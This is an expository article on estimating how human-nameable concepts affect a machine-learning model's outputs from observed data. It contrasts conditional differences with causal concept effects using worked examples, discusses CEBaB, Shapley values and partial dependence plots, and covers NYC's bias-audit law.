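# Estimating how concepts affect a model's outputs from observed data alone

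## The task and the data it starts from

Concept-based explanation techniques describe what a trained machine-learning model responds to in terms of properties that people can name, called concepts. A concept might be "contains a car" for a photograph or "praises the food" for a restaurant review. The model being explained, written f, takes an input and returns an output such as a probability or a star rating. The aim is to measure how much a concept changes that output. Some techniques do this by editing inputs or looking inside the model. Others use only an existing table of inputs, outputs and labels that show which concepts each input contains.

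*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of how such a table can mislead. Cars and bicycles often appear together in a collection of photos, with a correlation of 0.8. A classifier trained on the photos nevertheless recognises bicycles without relying on cars, so erasing the cars from the bicycle photos hardly changes its "bicycle" score. The score is still higher on average for photos with cars, because those photos are more likely to contain bicycles.

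A made-up example shows how large the gap can get. Suppose half the photos contain a car, and a bicycle appears in 90% of the photos with cars but only 10% of those without (a correlation of 0.8). Suppose also that the classifier gives 0.9 to any photo with a bicycle and 0.1 to any photo without one, whatever else is in it. The mean score is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 on photos with cars and 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 on photos without. The difference of 0.64 correctly predicts how scores differ between the two groups, but it is badly wrong as an estimate of how much the classifier uses cars, because cars have no effect on its score.

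Goyal and colleagues found the same pattern in a real network. They generated images of a single bar, trained the network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, and took the bar's colour as the concept. In one dataset, 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical ones were red. Flipping the colour of each bar changed the output by 0.00 on average, so the network did not use colour. The mean outputs for the two colours still differed by 0.21. A perfect classifier that used only orientation would produce a difference of 0.20 if the two orientations were equally common.

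### What the table holds

The dataset has one row per input. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) uses restaurant reviews from the booking site OpenTable, which crowdworkers labeled for four concepts: food, service, ambiance and noise. Each label is positive, negative or unknown, where unknown means the review expresses no view on that concept. The rows below follow this format, with made-up reviews and made-up outputs for a model f that predicts a rating from 1 to 5 stars.

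| Input | Output of f | Food | Service | Ambiance | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superb risotto, and our server could not have been kinder. | 4.8 | + | + | unknown | unknown |
| Cold soup, and nobody came near the table for half an hour. | 1.4 | − | − | unknown | unknown |
| Lovely room and a great steak, but slow service. | 3.9 | + | − | + | unknown |
| Bland pasta, though the staff were charming and it was nice and quiet. | 2.6 | − | + | unknown | + |
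| Good tacos. So loud that we had to shout. | 3.6 | + | unknown | unknown | − |

The task requires labels. In CEBaB, five crowdworkers judged each review to provide them, but for some of their tests Abraham and colleagues trained a second model to predict the labels instead.

A conditional expectation is an average over only the cases that meet a condition. Three of the rows have positive food, with outputs 4.8, 3.9 and 3.6, so the mean output given positive food is 4.1. This mean estimates E[f(X) | food = +], the average over all the reviews with positive food that could turn up, where the bar means "given". The mean given negative food is 2.0. The gap of 2.1 is the conditional difference, which Goyal and colleagues call CONEXP and treat as a "non-causal baseline with no intervention".

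### How the rows come about

Determining when such a gap reflects an effect of the concept requires an account of how inputs arise. A causal graph is a diagram of that account, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. *Causal evidence in health decision making*, a methods article, points out that leaving out an arrow is also an assumption, namely that the two variables have no causal relationship.

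In the graph for the reviews, background circumstances (which restaurant, which evening, what sort of diner) cause the concepts, such as good food or slow service, the concepts cause the text, and the text causes the output of f. Some background circumstances, such as the diner's writing style, affect the text directly rather than through any of the four concepts. The data-generating process is the full mechanism that produces the inputs. It includes the graph's arrows, exactly how each cause determines its effects, and how often each background circumstance occurs. Drawing the graph therefore takes far less knowledge than writing down the process.

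Only the last link, f itself, is known exactly, since anyone who can run f can give it any text and read the output. Goyal and colleagues therefore draw this link as a thick arrow and the links from concepts to image as thin ones. Nobody can write down how kitchens, waiters and moods determine the text, or how a street determines the pixels. The early part of the graph may also contain unlabelled concepts. In *MCCE*, Gao and Chen (2024) draw both labelled and unlabelled concepts feeding into the input, and note that complete labelling is rare in practice.

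A third variable can stand in several positions relative to a concept and the output, and each position calls for different treatment.

A confounder is a common cause of the concept and of something else in the input that affects the output. In the photos, it could be the kind of place. A busy city street puts both cars and bicycles in the frame, and the bicycles raise the score, so cars and scores rise together even if cars don't affect the score. Similarly, how well a restaurant is run affects both its food and its service. Papers often call the bicycle itself the confounding concept, which is slightly imprecise but practical, since a dataset may well have a label for bicycles and none for the kind of street. Comparing photos that match on bicycles removes this correlation just as well as matching on the kind of street.

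A mediator lies on the causal path from the concept to the output. *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from patients' descriptions of their symptoms. A cough can cause a sore throat, and the text given to the model mentions both, so part of the cough's effect on the output comes through the sore throat. Comparing only patients whose throats are equally sore removes that part, so it suits an estimate of the cough's direct effect but not of its total effect.

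A collider is a common effect of two variables. Good food and good service both raise the diner's rating. Even if they were unrelated across restaurants, three-star reviews that praise the food would tend to complain about the service, because something must have lowered the rating. Selecting reviews by rating therefore creates a link between food and service. To avoid this when estimating the effect of one concept in the restaurant graph, Gat and colleagues adjust for the other three concepts but not for the diner's rating.

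These cases can look the same in a table of correlations, because in each one a third column rises and falls with the other two. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, a guide to causal inference for anthropologists, notes that different causal structures can produce identical statistical associations. Choosing what to adjust for therefore requires knowledge from outside the table.

### Interventions and counterfactuals

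An intervention sets a concept to a chosen value instead of letting the process determine it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's do-operator denotes this. E[f(X) | car = 1] is the mean output on photos that happen to contain a car. E[f(X) | do(car = 1)] is what the mean output would be if someone put a car into every scene without changing the street or anything else the car does not affect.

With the made-up figures, the first quantity is 0.82. The second is 0.5 (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1), because half of the photos contain a bicycle and adding cars would not change that. Removing the cars from every scene also gives 0.5. The causal concept effect, which is the difference between the two interventions, is therefore zero, whereas the conditional difference was 0.64.

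A counterfactual concerns one input. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the outcome of an intervention with all background variables held fixed. For the steak review above, that means the same diner on the same evening with the same writing habits, but with quick service. If f gave the resulting text 4.6 stars instead of 3.9, the effect of the change for that review would be 0.7 stars. No log contains both versions, because the evening happened only once. An exact counterfactual also requires the complete data-generating process, as Gat and colleagues note, so in practice people write or generate approximations.

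### Non-causal explanation methods and their boundary

Gat and colleagues define an explanation method as non-causal if its result is a function of the set of triplets formed by taking the input, output and treatment assignment from each row. "Treatment" is the causal-inference term for the concept whose effect is in question. Their example is the conditional difference, but the function can be arbitrarily complex.

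The formal definition of a non-causal method lists the labels of only one concept. The main text describes such a method more broadly, as any function of the observed data. Under that description, a regression that uses the labels of all four restaurant concepts is also a non-causal method.

Several kinds of method fall outside:

- Editing inputs. *OCCAM* (2026) presents a method for image classifiers that removes one concept from a picture and records how the prediction changes.
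- Generating counterfactuals. Gat and colleagues prompt a language model to rewrite a text with one concept changed and the confounding concepts held fixed. Goyal and colleagues train an image generator for the same purpose. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) relies on a causal model of the concepts and a mapping from concepts to inputs, neither of which is in the table.
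- Changing activations, the numbers that a network computes on the way from input to output. One method that Abraham and colleagues tested, iterative nullspace projection, deletes a concept from the network's internal representation of a text and then looks at the prediction.
- Using weights or gradients. TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, measures how sensitive the output is to a small push of the internal representation in the direction of a concept.

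This distinction is different from the one between black-box methods and other methods. *OCCAM* treats the classifier as a black box, sending it pictures and receiving scores, but it is outside the definition because it sends pictures with something removed. Methods outside the definition don't always give a causal answer either. TCAV is outside because it reads gradients, yet Goyal and colleagues got a TCAV score of 0.76 out of a possible 1 for the bar colour that the network ignored.

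Matching is hard to classify. It replaces the missing counterfactual with a real input that has the wanted concept value and is otherwise similar. If an analyst picks the match by concept labels alone, the result is a function of the observed data. But Gat and colleagues also count matches as approximate counterfactuals, which they define as inputs on which the model's output equals its output on the true counterfactual, up to an error that averages zero. A method can meet both definitions, and an analyst cannot tell from the observed data whether it meets the second.

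"Non-causal" describes what goes into a method, and the resulting estimate can still equal the causal effect. Where there is no confounding, even the plain conditional difference estimates that effect correctly. The name reflects a theorem by Gat and colleagues that a hidden confounder can make any such method rank two concepts in the wrong order.

### Why people use observed data anyway

The data often exist already. A company that has run a classifier for a year may have the inputs and outputs on file and lack only the concept labels. Estimating effects from these data also requires no access to the model. Abraham and colleagues list the access that each method in their comparison requires. The conditional difference and the S-learner (a single regression of the output on all the concept labels) require none, TCAV and iterative nullspace projection require the model's weights, and CausaLM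 requires control over the training. Of these methods, an outside auditor who has only a file of past decisions can use just the conditional difference and the S-learner.

Generating counterfactuals also takes time and money. Gat and colleagues found that ChatGPT took about four minutes to write one counterfactual for each of 100 short texts, while matching on predicted concept labels took about two seconds. Those timings are from 2023 and newer models will have changed them, but averaging a log requires no generation. Some organisations also cannot send their texts to an outside server for privacy reasons.

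Some concepts cannot be edited without changing something else in the text. Restaurant reviews are a fairly easy case, and in CEBaB, 99% of the edits to a concept received the intended label. Even so, the crowdworkers often had to rewrite much of the text, which can alter its tone or length along with the intended concept, such as service. Language models can also edit inconsistently. When Gat and colleagues asked GPT-4 to weaken a patient's cough and told it that this could affect the sore throat, it changed the sore throat in one version but not in another.

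Images can be even harder to edit. Goyal and colleagues consider the effect of the concept "male" on a classifier for doctors. The ideal edit would replace every male doctor in a photo with a female doctor in the same clothes and position, which they call difficult. It is easier to sort existing photos by the doctor's gender, since this requires only labels.

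## Choosing the quantity to estimate

The question "how much does a cough affect this model's output?" can have several correct answers, because it doesn't specify which cases to compare. In a made-up example, a clinic uses a model to score the urgency of patients' messages from 0 to 1. Every message starts at 0.2. A sore throat adds 0.3 and a fever adds 0.2. A cough adds 0.3 if the patient also has a fever, and 0.1 otherwise.

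Half of the patients have flu. Everyone with flu has a fever, and nobody else does. A cough affects 80% of the patients with flu and 20% of the others. A cough can cause a sore throat, so 60% of the patients with a cough have a sore throat, compared with 20% of those without a cough, whether or not they have flu. Patients mention all their symptoms. Flu is a confounder and the sore throat is a mediator.

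### Five answers to one question

The conditional difference answers "how do scores differ between messages with a cough and messages without one?" Writing C = 1 for messages with a cough and C = 0 for the others, it is

E[f(X) | C = 1] − E[f(X) | C = 0].

The two means are 0.80 and 0.30, so the conditional difference is 0.50. Some of this gap comes from fever, which affects 80% of the patients with a cough and 20% of those without.

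The causal concept effect (CaCE) answers "how much higher would the average score be if everyone had a cough than if nobody did?" It replaces the condition with an intervention:

E[f(X) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(X) | do(C = 0)].

Giving everyone a cough would not change who has a fever. The cough itself would add 0.20 on average (0.3 for half the patients and 0.1 for the rest). It would also raise the share of patients with a sore throat from 20% to 60%, which would add another 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The CaCE is therefore 0.32.

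The size of this effect depends on the process that produces the inputs, and Goyal and colleagues include that process in their notation. They contrast the natural process that puts cars into street scenes with the simpler process of pasting a fixed picture of a car into existing photos. A classifier could respond differently to the two. Their equations also hold all other concepts fixed when one changes, which they note can be impossible if some concepts are mutually exclusive. In the clinic example, those equations would leave everyone's throat unchanged and give 0.20. The 0.32 comes from a broader definition of CaCE, in which changing the cough can also change the throat.

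The direct effect answers "how much does the score respond to the cough itself, apart from any symptoms it causes?" If M is the mediator, here the sore throat, the direct effect is

E[f(X) | do(C = 1, M = m)] − E[f(X) | do(C = 0, M = m)].

The direct effect is 0.20 in the example. *Causal Dependence Plots* (Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, 2023) distinguishes two ways to hold a mediator fixed. One sets it to the same value for everyone, and the other leaves each case at its own observed value, which gives what the paper calls the natural direct effect. Both give 0.20 here because a cough adds the same amount whether or not the throat is sore. They could differ if the model gave extra weight to having both symptoms.

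An average can also hide differences between groups. The effect within a subgroup G = g answers "how much would the average score change for this kind of patient?":

E[f(X) | do(C = 1), G = g] − E[f(X) | do(C = 0), G = g].

Statisticians call the average effect within a group the conditional average treatment effect. For patients with a fever it is 0.3 + 0.12 = 0.42, and for the others it is 0.1 + 0.12 = 0.22. The definition is simplest when the concept cannot change who belongs to the group. Fever meets this condition because coughing does not cause it, but a sore throat would not, because coughing can cause one.

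Finally, the individual causal concept effect (ICaCE) answers "how much would the score change for this message?" Abraham and colleagues define it for an input x that arose from background circumstances u. Changing the concept to c′ has the effect

E[f(X) | do(C = c′), U = u] − f(x).

The first term is an average because the same circumstances could lead to differently worded texts. Suppose a patient has a cough, a fever and a sore throat, which gives a score of 1.0. If the throat would have been sore anyway, removing the cough lowers the score to 0.7, an effect of −0.3. If the cough caused the sore throat, removing the cough also removes the sore throat, and the score falls to 0.4, an effect of −0.6. We cannot tell from the clinic's log alone which is true for this patient.

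### Choosing the values and the outcome

A concept with more than two values also requires choosing which two to compare. In the five restaurant reviews in the first table, the mean output is 3.7 stars for positive service, 2.65 for negative service and 3.6 for "unknown", where the review does not mention service. The mean for positive service is therefore 1.05 stars higher than for negative service but only 0.1 higher than for unknown. Five reviews are far too few to trust either difference, but the two comparisons would answer different questions however many reviews there were. Merging "negative" and "unknown" into "not positive" would give a third answer, which depends on how common each of the two is.

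The effect also depends on whether the outcome is people's rating of a text or the model's prediction. Abraham and colleagues give the toy example of a review that praises the lobster and the decor, complains about a rude waiter, and gives 4 stars overall. Changing the lobster from excellent to terrible lowers the rating to 2, an effect of −2 on how people judge the text. If a model's prediction fell from 4 stars to 3 for the same edit, the effect on the model would be −1. Only the second effect explains the model, though comparing the two could show that the model gives food too little weight.

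### What it means to change a concept

All the causal quantities require specifying what else changes when the concept changes. CEBaB's labels come from the text, so two identical reviews should have the same labels, and changing a label means changing the text.

Other labels come from metadata, which is information stored alongside the input, such as an author's gender in an account profile. A man and a woman could write the same review, so changing the author's gender doesn't necessarily change the text. If it doesn't, a model that receives only the text gives the same output.

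"The effect of the author's gender" could therefore refer to several different changes:

- Correcting the gender in the profile leaves the text alone, so the effect on f is exactly zero.
- Changing a name or a phrase such as "my husband" alters how the text presents its author. The concept is then "reads as written by a woman", which people can label from the text.
- Supposing that the author had been of another gender all along could change what they wrote about and how. The effect could be large even though f never receives the author's gender, but it is hard to say what else about the person's life would have been different.

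The same distinction is easier to handle when a model takes a table of features. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, separate a person's true features from the values fed into the algorithm. For example, an analyst can change the gender entry in a loan model's input without changing the person, whereas free text has no separate entry for gender.

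Labels for food and service can also describe either the restaurant or the review. Abraham and colleagues had crowdworkers edit each review to say what the diner would have written if one part of the experience, such as the food, had been different. The imagined change was in the restaurant, but other crowdworkers then labelled the edited text. The meal and the review can differ, since a diner may eat a bad meal and not mention it. The value "unknown" describes only the review, because the food had some quality whether or not anyone wrote about it. A label from a food inspector's records would therefore measure a different concept from "praises the food".

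The conditional difference requires none of these decisions. An analyst can compare the model's mean output on men's profiles with its mean output on women's profiles without saying what it would mean to change someone's gender.

### When the conditional difference is the right target

Some questions concern only the outputs a model gives to the inputs it receives, such as what score to expect for the clinic's next message that mentions a cough. The answer is 0.80, the average for such messages. The interventional mean, E[f(X) | do(C = 1)], is only 0.68, because it also assigns a cough to patients who don't have one, and they are less likely to have a fever. The forecast of 0.80 holds only while the mix of patients stays similar. If an outbreak of whooping cough brought in many patients without a fever, the forecast would be too high.

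The conditional difference is also the quantity to use when monitoring for disparities. Suppose a social media company tracks how often its moderation model flags posts in two dialects. If the difference in flag rates grows from 2 to 6 percentage points in a month, the company has reason to investigate, whatever the cause.

Demographic parity is a fairness criterion that requires a model to give favourable outputs at the same rate in each group. When f is 1 for a favourable output and 0 for any other, the conditional difference between groups must be zero. Adjusting for other concepts would estimate a different quantity. If a hiring tool penalises career gaps and more women than men have them, comparing only men and women with similar gaps could remove the disparity that the criterion is meant to detect.

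New York City's Local Law 144 requires a closely related calculation. Employers may not use an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has carried out a bias audit of the tool within the past year. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the method. The auditor first calculates a selection rate for each category of sex, race or ethnicity, and for combinations of them. This is the number of people selected divided by the number who applied or were considered. The auditor then calculates

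impact ratio = selection rate of the category ÷ selection rate of the most selected category.

In one of the department's examples, employers selected 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%). White applicants had the highest rate of any racial or ethnic category, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.436 ÷ 0.517 = 0.84. The conditional difference is 43.6 − 51.7 = −8.1 percentage points.

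For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each category that scores above the median for all applicants. This discards information about how far above or below the median people score. The company Holistic AI warned in its comments on the draft, which appear on the department's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, that the metric could be misleading if scores cluster around two separate values.

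The audits normally use historical data from the tool's use, and the required calculation doesn't adjust for experience or qualifications. A low ratio therefore shows that selection is unequal, which is what the audit is meant to detect, but it can't show whether the tool responds to race itself or to some other difference between the applicants.

The rules took effect on 5 July 2023, and National Law Review's *US Employers Face Evolving State Obligations for Human Resources AI / ADMT Use* still described the law as in force in autumn 2026. Enforcement has been weak. The New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same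 audits. Three quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about these tools never reached the department. The department has since agreed to most of the recommended changes. It can impose penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* explains that a poor impact ratio does not itself oblige an employer to do anything. But an employer can be liable under state law if its tool has a discriminatory effect, unless the employer can show that the tool is job-related and necessary for the business and that no less discriminatory practice would work. That defence requires evidence beyond the selection rates.

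### The same choice in feature attribution

Researchers who explain models of tabular data have long disagreed about a similar choice. Their methods divide a single output among features such as age and income. A feature's Shapley value, a concept from game theory, is the average change in the expected output when that feature is revealed, taken over every order in which the features can be revealed one at a time.

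Researchers disagree about how to calculate the expected output when only some features are known. Let S be the known features and R the rest. The observational version is E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], which averages over cases that share the known values. The interventional version is E[f(x_S, X_R)], which fixes the known features at their values and averages over values of the rest drawn from the whole population. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice a "source of controversy".

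Janzing and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that uses only the first of two features that are always equal. In the earlier photo example, suppose half of the photos contain a bicycle, cars appear in exactly the same photos, and the model outputs 1 if there is a bicycle and 0 if not. For a photo with both, the output is 0.5 above average. In the observational version, revealing the car first raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, because every photo with a car also has a bicycle, and revealing the bicycle afterwards adds nothing. In the reverse order, the bicycle gets all the credit, so each feature gets 0.25 on average. In the interventional version, the bicycle gets 0.5 and the car gets zero.

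Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional version is correct because a feature the model doesn't use should get no credit. This version also requires very little causal knowledge. An analyst has to know that the model's inputs cause its output, but not how cars and bicycles are related in the world.

One argument for the observational version is that the interventional version can create odd inputs, such as a photo with a car but no bicycle when the two always appear together. A model's output on such inputs may be a poor guide to how it behaves in use. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) adds that separating a model from the data it is used on does not help assess its effect on real populations. Observational values can also reveal proxies. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a model to predict mortality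 from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index received credit in the observational version because it correlates with features the model did use, even though the model did not use body mass index itself. An auditor could look for indirect dependence on a protected characteristic in the same way.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the application, and they tested each version on a task that suits it. For a model of loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's features by their Shapley values and set the features to their averages one by one. Following the interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk much faster. This test favours the interventional version almost by construction, because in a linear model a feature's interventional value is exactly the change in output from setting that feature to its average.

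In their second test, they used the values to study the world rather than the model. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes, and fitted a lasso, a type of regression that tends to pick only a few features from each correlated group. Ranking the genes by observational values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values, because the observational values also gave credit to genes that the lasso had dropped but that were correlated with ones it kept.

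The observational version suits questions about what a feature reveals about the output, and the interventional version suits questions about what the model uses. However, the interventional version is much less simple when the features are concepts in a text. An analyst can change a column in a table but cannot enter "negative food" directly into a model that takes reviews as input. The analyst has to change the text itself, which again raises the question of how concepts produce texts.

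*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third version, in which setting one feature also changes the features it causes in the real world. For the clinic, this would attribute part of the sore throat's effect to the cough, as the CaCE of 0.32 does.

### Partial dependence plots

A partial dependence plot uses the same calculation as the interventional version, usually for one feature at a time. For each value x of the feature, it shows the average output when every row has that value and keeps its own values for everything else:

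PD(x) = (1/n) Σ f(x, rᵢ),

where rᵢ contains the other features in row i and n is the number of rows.

Zhao and Hastie, in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, observe that the formula for a partial dependence plot is exactly the formula for back-door adjustment, a standard way to remove confounding. The plot always shows how the model's output changes when an analyst changes the feature being plotted. It can also estimate the feature's causal effect on the real outcome that the model predicts, but only if the other features satisfy the back-door criterion, as *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) explains. Roughly, they must account for all the confounding and include nothing that the plotted feature affects. The model must also predict the outcome well.

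Loftus and colleagues prove that a partial dependence plot shows a natural direct effect if the other features include mediators. Their example uses parents' income P, school funding F and graduates' starting salary S, where F = 2P³ and S = F − P², apart from random noise. Suppose a model has learned the second equation exactly. Raising P from 0.5 to 1 lowers its prediction by 0.75 if funding stays the same, so the partial dependence plot slopes downwards. But the higher income also raises funding by 1.75, so the total effect is an increase of 1.

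The result also applies to concept labels. If an analyst draws a partial dependence plot for one concept C from an S-learner's regression, the difference between the plot's values at C = 1 and C = 0 is the S-learner's average estimate. Whether this estimate equals the CaCE depends on the same condition, with f's output as the outcome and the other concepts as the remaining features.

### Matching the question to the quantity

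The last column gives the answers for a cough in the clinic example.

| Question | Quantity | Clinic example |
|---|---|---|
| What output should we expect for similar inputs with this concept? | Conditional mean | 0.80 |
| How do outputs differ between inputs with and without the concept? | Conditional difference | 0.50 |
| How much would setting the concept change the average output? | CaCE | 0.32 |
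| How much of that change does not pass through other concepts? | Direct effect | 0.20 |
| How much would the average change for one kind of input? | Effect within a subgroup | 0.42 with a fever, 0.22 without |
| How much would the output change for this input? | ICaCE | −0.3 or −0.6 for removing one patient's cough |

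## Computing the conditional difference and reading it

Computing a conditional difference takes four steps:

1. Choose a concept C and two of its values, c and c′.
2. Put the inputs labelled c′ in one group and those labelled c in another, leaving out the rest.
3. Average the outputs of f within each group.
4. Subtract the mean for c from the mean for c′.

If n′ inputs have the label c′ and n have the label c, the formula is

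CONEXP(c → c′) = (1/n′) Σ f(x | C = c′) − (1/n) Σ f(x | C = c),

where each sum runs over the inputs in that group. Swapping the two values only changes the sign.

A concept with three values has three pairs to compare, but any two of the differences determine the third. With many values, listing every pair becomes impractical.

Goyal and colleagues had 13 colours in one experiment, so they took each image's own colour as the starting value and averaged over the others. This gives one number for the whole concept, but a rare colour counts for as much as a common one.

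Abraham and colleagues point out that the estimate does not depend on the text, so it is the same for every input with the same starting value. If the conditional difference for service is 1.05 stars, that is the predicted change both for a review that mentions the waiter in passing and for one that complains about nothing else. The method can describe a model's average behaviour, but it can't identify the reviews on which service matters most.

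### Outputs with several classes

Many classifiers return a probability for each class instead of a single score. The same steps then apply to each class separately. Here is a made-up example for a model that gives a probability to each star rating:

| Mean output | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive service | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Negative service | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
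| Difference | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.05 | +0.15 | +0.30 |

The differences add up to zero because the probabilities in each of the first two rows add up to 1. With only two classes, the two differences are equal and opposite, so one of them is enough.

With more classes, people often want a single number. One way to get it is to multiply each difference by its number of stars and add the results, which gives 1.4 stars. This makes sense for ratings but not for unordered classes such as "cat" and "lorry".

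For a ten-class task, Goyal and colleagues averaged the absolute differences over the classes. In the example above, this average is 0.18. It measures how far the probabilities move but not in which direction. Its maximum also depends on the number of classes. Absolute differences between two sets of probabilities add up to at most 2, so the average cannot exceed 0.4 with five classes or 0.2 with ten.

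In one of their tables of concept effects, Abraham and colleagues replaced the probabilities with the most probable rating. The table is easy to read, but it omits any change that doesn't alter the top rating, such as a fall in that rating's probability from 0.9 to 0.6.

### Attaching an interval

If the inputs are independent draws from some larger population, the standard error of the difference is

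SE = √(s′²/n′ + s²/n),

where s′ and s are the standard deviations of the outputs in the two groups. The estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives an approximate 95% confidence interval.

The smaller group usually determines the precision. If each group has a standard deviation of 0.2, two groups of 500 give a standard error of 0.013, whereas groups of 990 and 10 give 0.064. This matters for concepts that people rarely mention. CEBaB, including its edited texts, has 5,726 texts that are positive about the food but only 1,365 that are positive about the noise level.

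Alternatively, the analyst can use the bootstrap, which doesn't need a formula. The analyst draws rows at random from the dataset, with replacement, until the new dataset is as large as the original, and then computes the difference again. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The same code works for other summaries, such as the number of stars in the example above.

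Both methods give intervals that are too narrow if the rows are not independent. CEBaB's 2,299 original reviews cover only 1,084 restaurants, and two diners at the same restaurant are likely to agree about the food. The bootstrap can allow for this by drawing restaurants, each with all its reviews, instead of single reviews.

The interval reflects the uncertainty from the choice of inputs, with f held fixed. Retraining f would also change its outputs, so Abraham and colleagues trained each model with five random seeds and averaged the results. This approach suits a study of a type of model, but someone auditing one deployed model needs only that model's outputs.

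### A table of 1,000 reviews

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 reviews, and a model f returns the probability that the diner would recommend the restaurant. Every review describes the food and the service as good or bad. The output is

f = 0.2 + 0.5 × (good food) + 0.1 × (good service),

where each concept counts as 1 if it is good and 0 if it is bad. Neither concept causes the other. They tend to occur together because well-run restaurants do both well.

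| Food | Service | Number of reviews | Output of f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 400 | 0.8 |
| Good | Bad | 100 | 0.7 |
| Bad | Good | 100 | 0.3 |
| Bad | Bad | 400 | 0.2 |

The mean output for good service is (400 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.3) ÷ 500 = 0.7. For bad service it is (100 × 0.7 + 400 × 0.2) ÷ 500 = 0.3. The conditional difference is 0.4, which is four times the 0.1 effect in the formula.

The estimate for food is much better. The means are 0.78 and 0.22, so the conditional difference is 0.56, compared with an effect of 0.5. Each estimate includes part of the other concept's effect. This inflates the estimate for service proportionally more, because service has a small effect and food has a large one. A concept is therefore most likely to look far more important than it is when it matters little to the model but often occurs alongside concepts that matter a lot.

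More data would make the wrong answer look more certain without correcting it. The outputs in each service group have a standard deviation of 0.2, so the 95% interval for service runs from 0.375 to 0.425. With 100,000 reviews in the same proportions, it would run from about 0.398 to 0.402. Both intervals are accurate for the conditional difference, but neither contains the true effect of 0.1.

### Where the extra 0.3 comes from

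Each input has two possible outputs: Y₁, which f would return if the input had the concept, and Y₀, which f would return if it did not. The dataset contains only one of them for each input. The conditional difference compares Y₁ in one group with Y₀ in the other:

CONEXP = E[Y₁ | C = 1] − E[Y₀ | C = 0].

Now add and subtract E[Y₀ | C = 1], the mean output that the inputs with the concept would have had without it:

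CONEXP = (E[Y₁ | C = 1] − E[Y₀ | C = 1]) + (E[Y₀ | C = 1] − E[Y₀ | C = 0]).

The first bracket is the average effect of the concept on the inputs that have it. The second is the gap that would remain between the two groups even if no input had the concept. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a statistics textbook, calls the second bracket selection bias and the raw difference the "prima facie" causal effect, meaning the effect as it appears at first sight.

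Of the 1,000 reviews, 500 have good service, and their mean output is 0.7. If their service had been bad, 400 of them would have scored 0.7 and 100 would have scored 0.2, for a mean of 0.6. The effect is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. The reviews with bad service average 0.3, so the gap is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. The effect and the gap add up to 0.4, the difference between the two groups' mean outputs.

The gap of 0.3 comes from the food. Good food appears in 80% of the reviews with good service and 20% of those with bad service. It adds 0.5 to the output, so the gap is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.3. Comparing reviews with the same food quality would remove the gap.

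### When the effect differs between inputs

The average effect on the inputs that have the concept may differ from the CaCE, which averages over all inputs. Let p be the share of inputs with the concept, T the average effect on those inputs and U the average effect on the others. Then

CaCE = pT + (1 − p)U,

which rearranges to T = CaCE + (1 − p)(T − U). Substituting this into the earlier equation gives

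CONEXP = CaCE + (E[Y₀ | C = 1] − E[Y₀ | C = 0]) + (1 − p)(T − U).

*Potential Outcomes Causal Model*, a chapter of the economics textbook *Causal Inference: The Mixtape*, derives the same formula and calls the last term heterogeneous treatment effect bias. That term is zero for the 1,000 reviews because good service adds 0.1 to each one.

The last term is not zero in the clinic example, where a cough adds more to the urgency score of patients with a fever (0.42) than of those without one (0.22). Half of the patients have a cough, and 80% of those also have a fever, so the cough adds an average of 0.8 × 0.42 + 0.2 × 0.22 = 0.38 to their scores. Only 20% of the patients without a cough have a fever, so a cough would add an average of 0.26 to theirs. The last term is therefore 0.5 × (0.38 − 0.26) = 0.06.

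If nobody had a cough, the patients who now have one would still average 0.42, because more of them have a fever. The others average 0.30, so the gap is 0.12. The full sum is

0.50 = 0.32 (CaCE) + 0.12 (gap without coughs) + 0.06 (unequal effects).

Fairness researchers use a similar breakdown and call the conditional difference between two groups the total variation. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) splits it into a total effect and a remainder from non-causal associations. *Practical Guide for Causal Pathways and Sub-group Disparity Analysis* (2024) also separates the direct effect from the effect through mediators. For the clinic, the conditional difference of 0.50 would consist of a direct effect of 0.20, an effect of 0.12 through the sore throat, and a non-causal part of 0.18.

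An analyst can calculate these sums only because the examples specify how f responds to each concept and how the concepts affect one another. With a real dataset, the analyst can compute the total but not the separate terms, because each term depends on outputs for inputs that do not exist.

The extra terms disappear without any adjustment if the concept's value is independent of both possible outputs. The two groups would then have equal mean outputs with the concept and equal mean outputs without it, so the conditional difference equals the CaCE. A tester can ensure this independence by tossing a coin to decide whether each test review should describe good or bad service. It is not guaranteed for reviews that diners wrote on their own.

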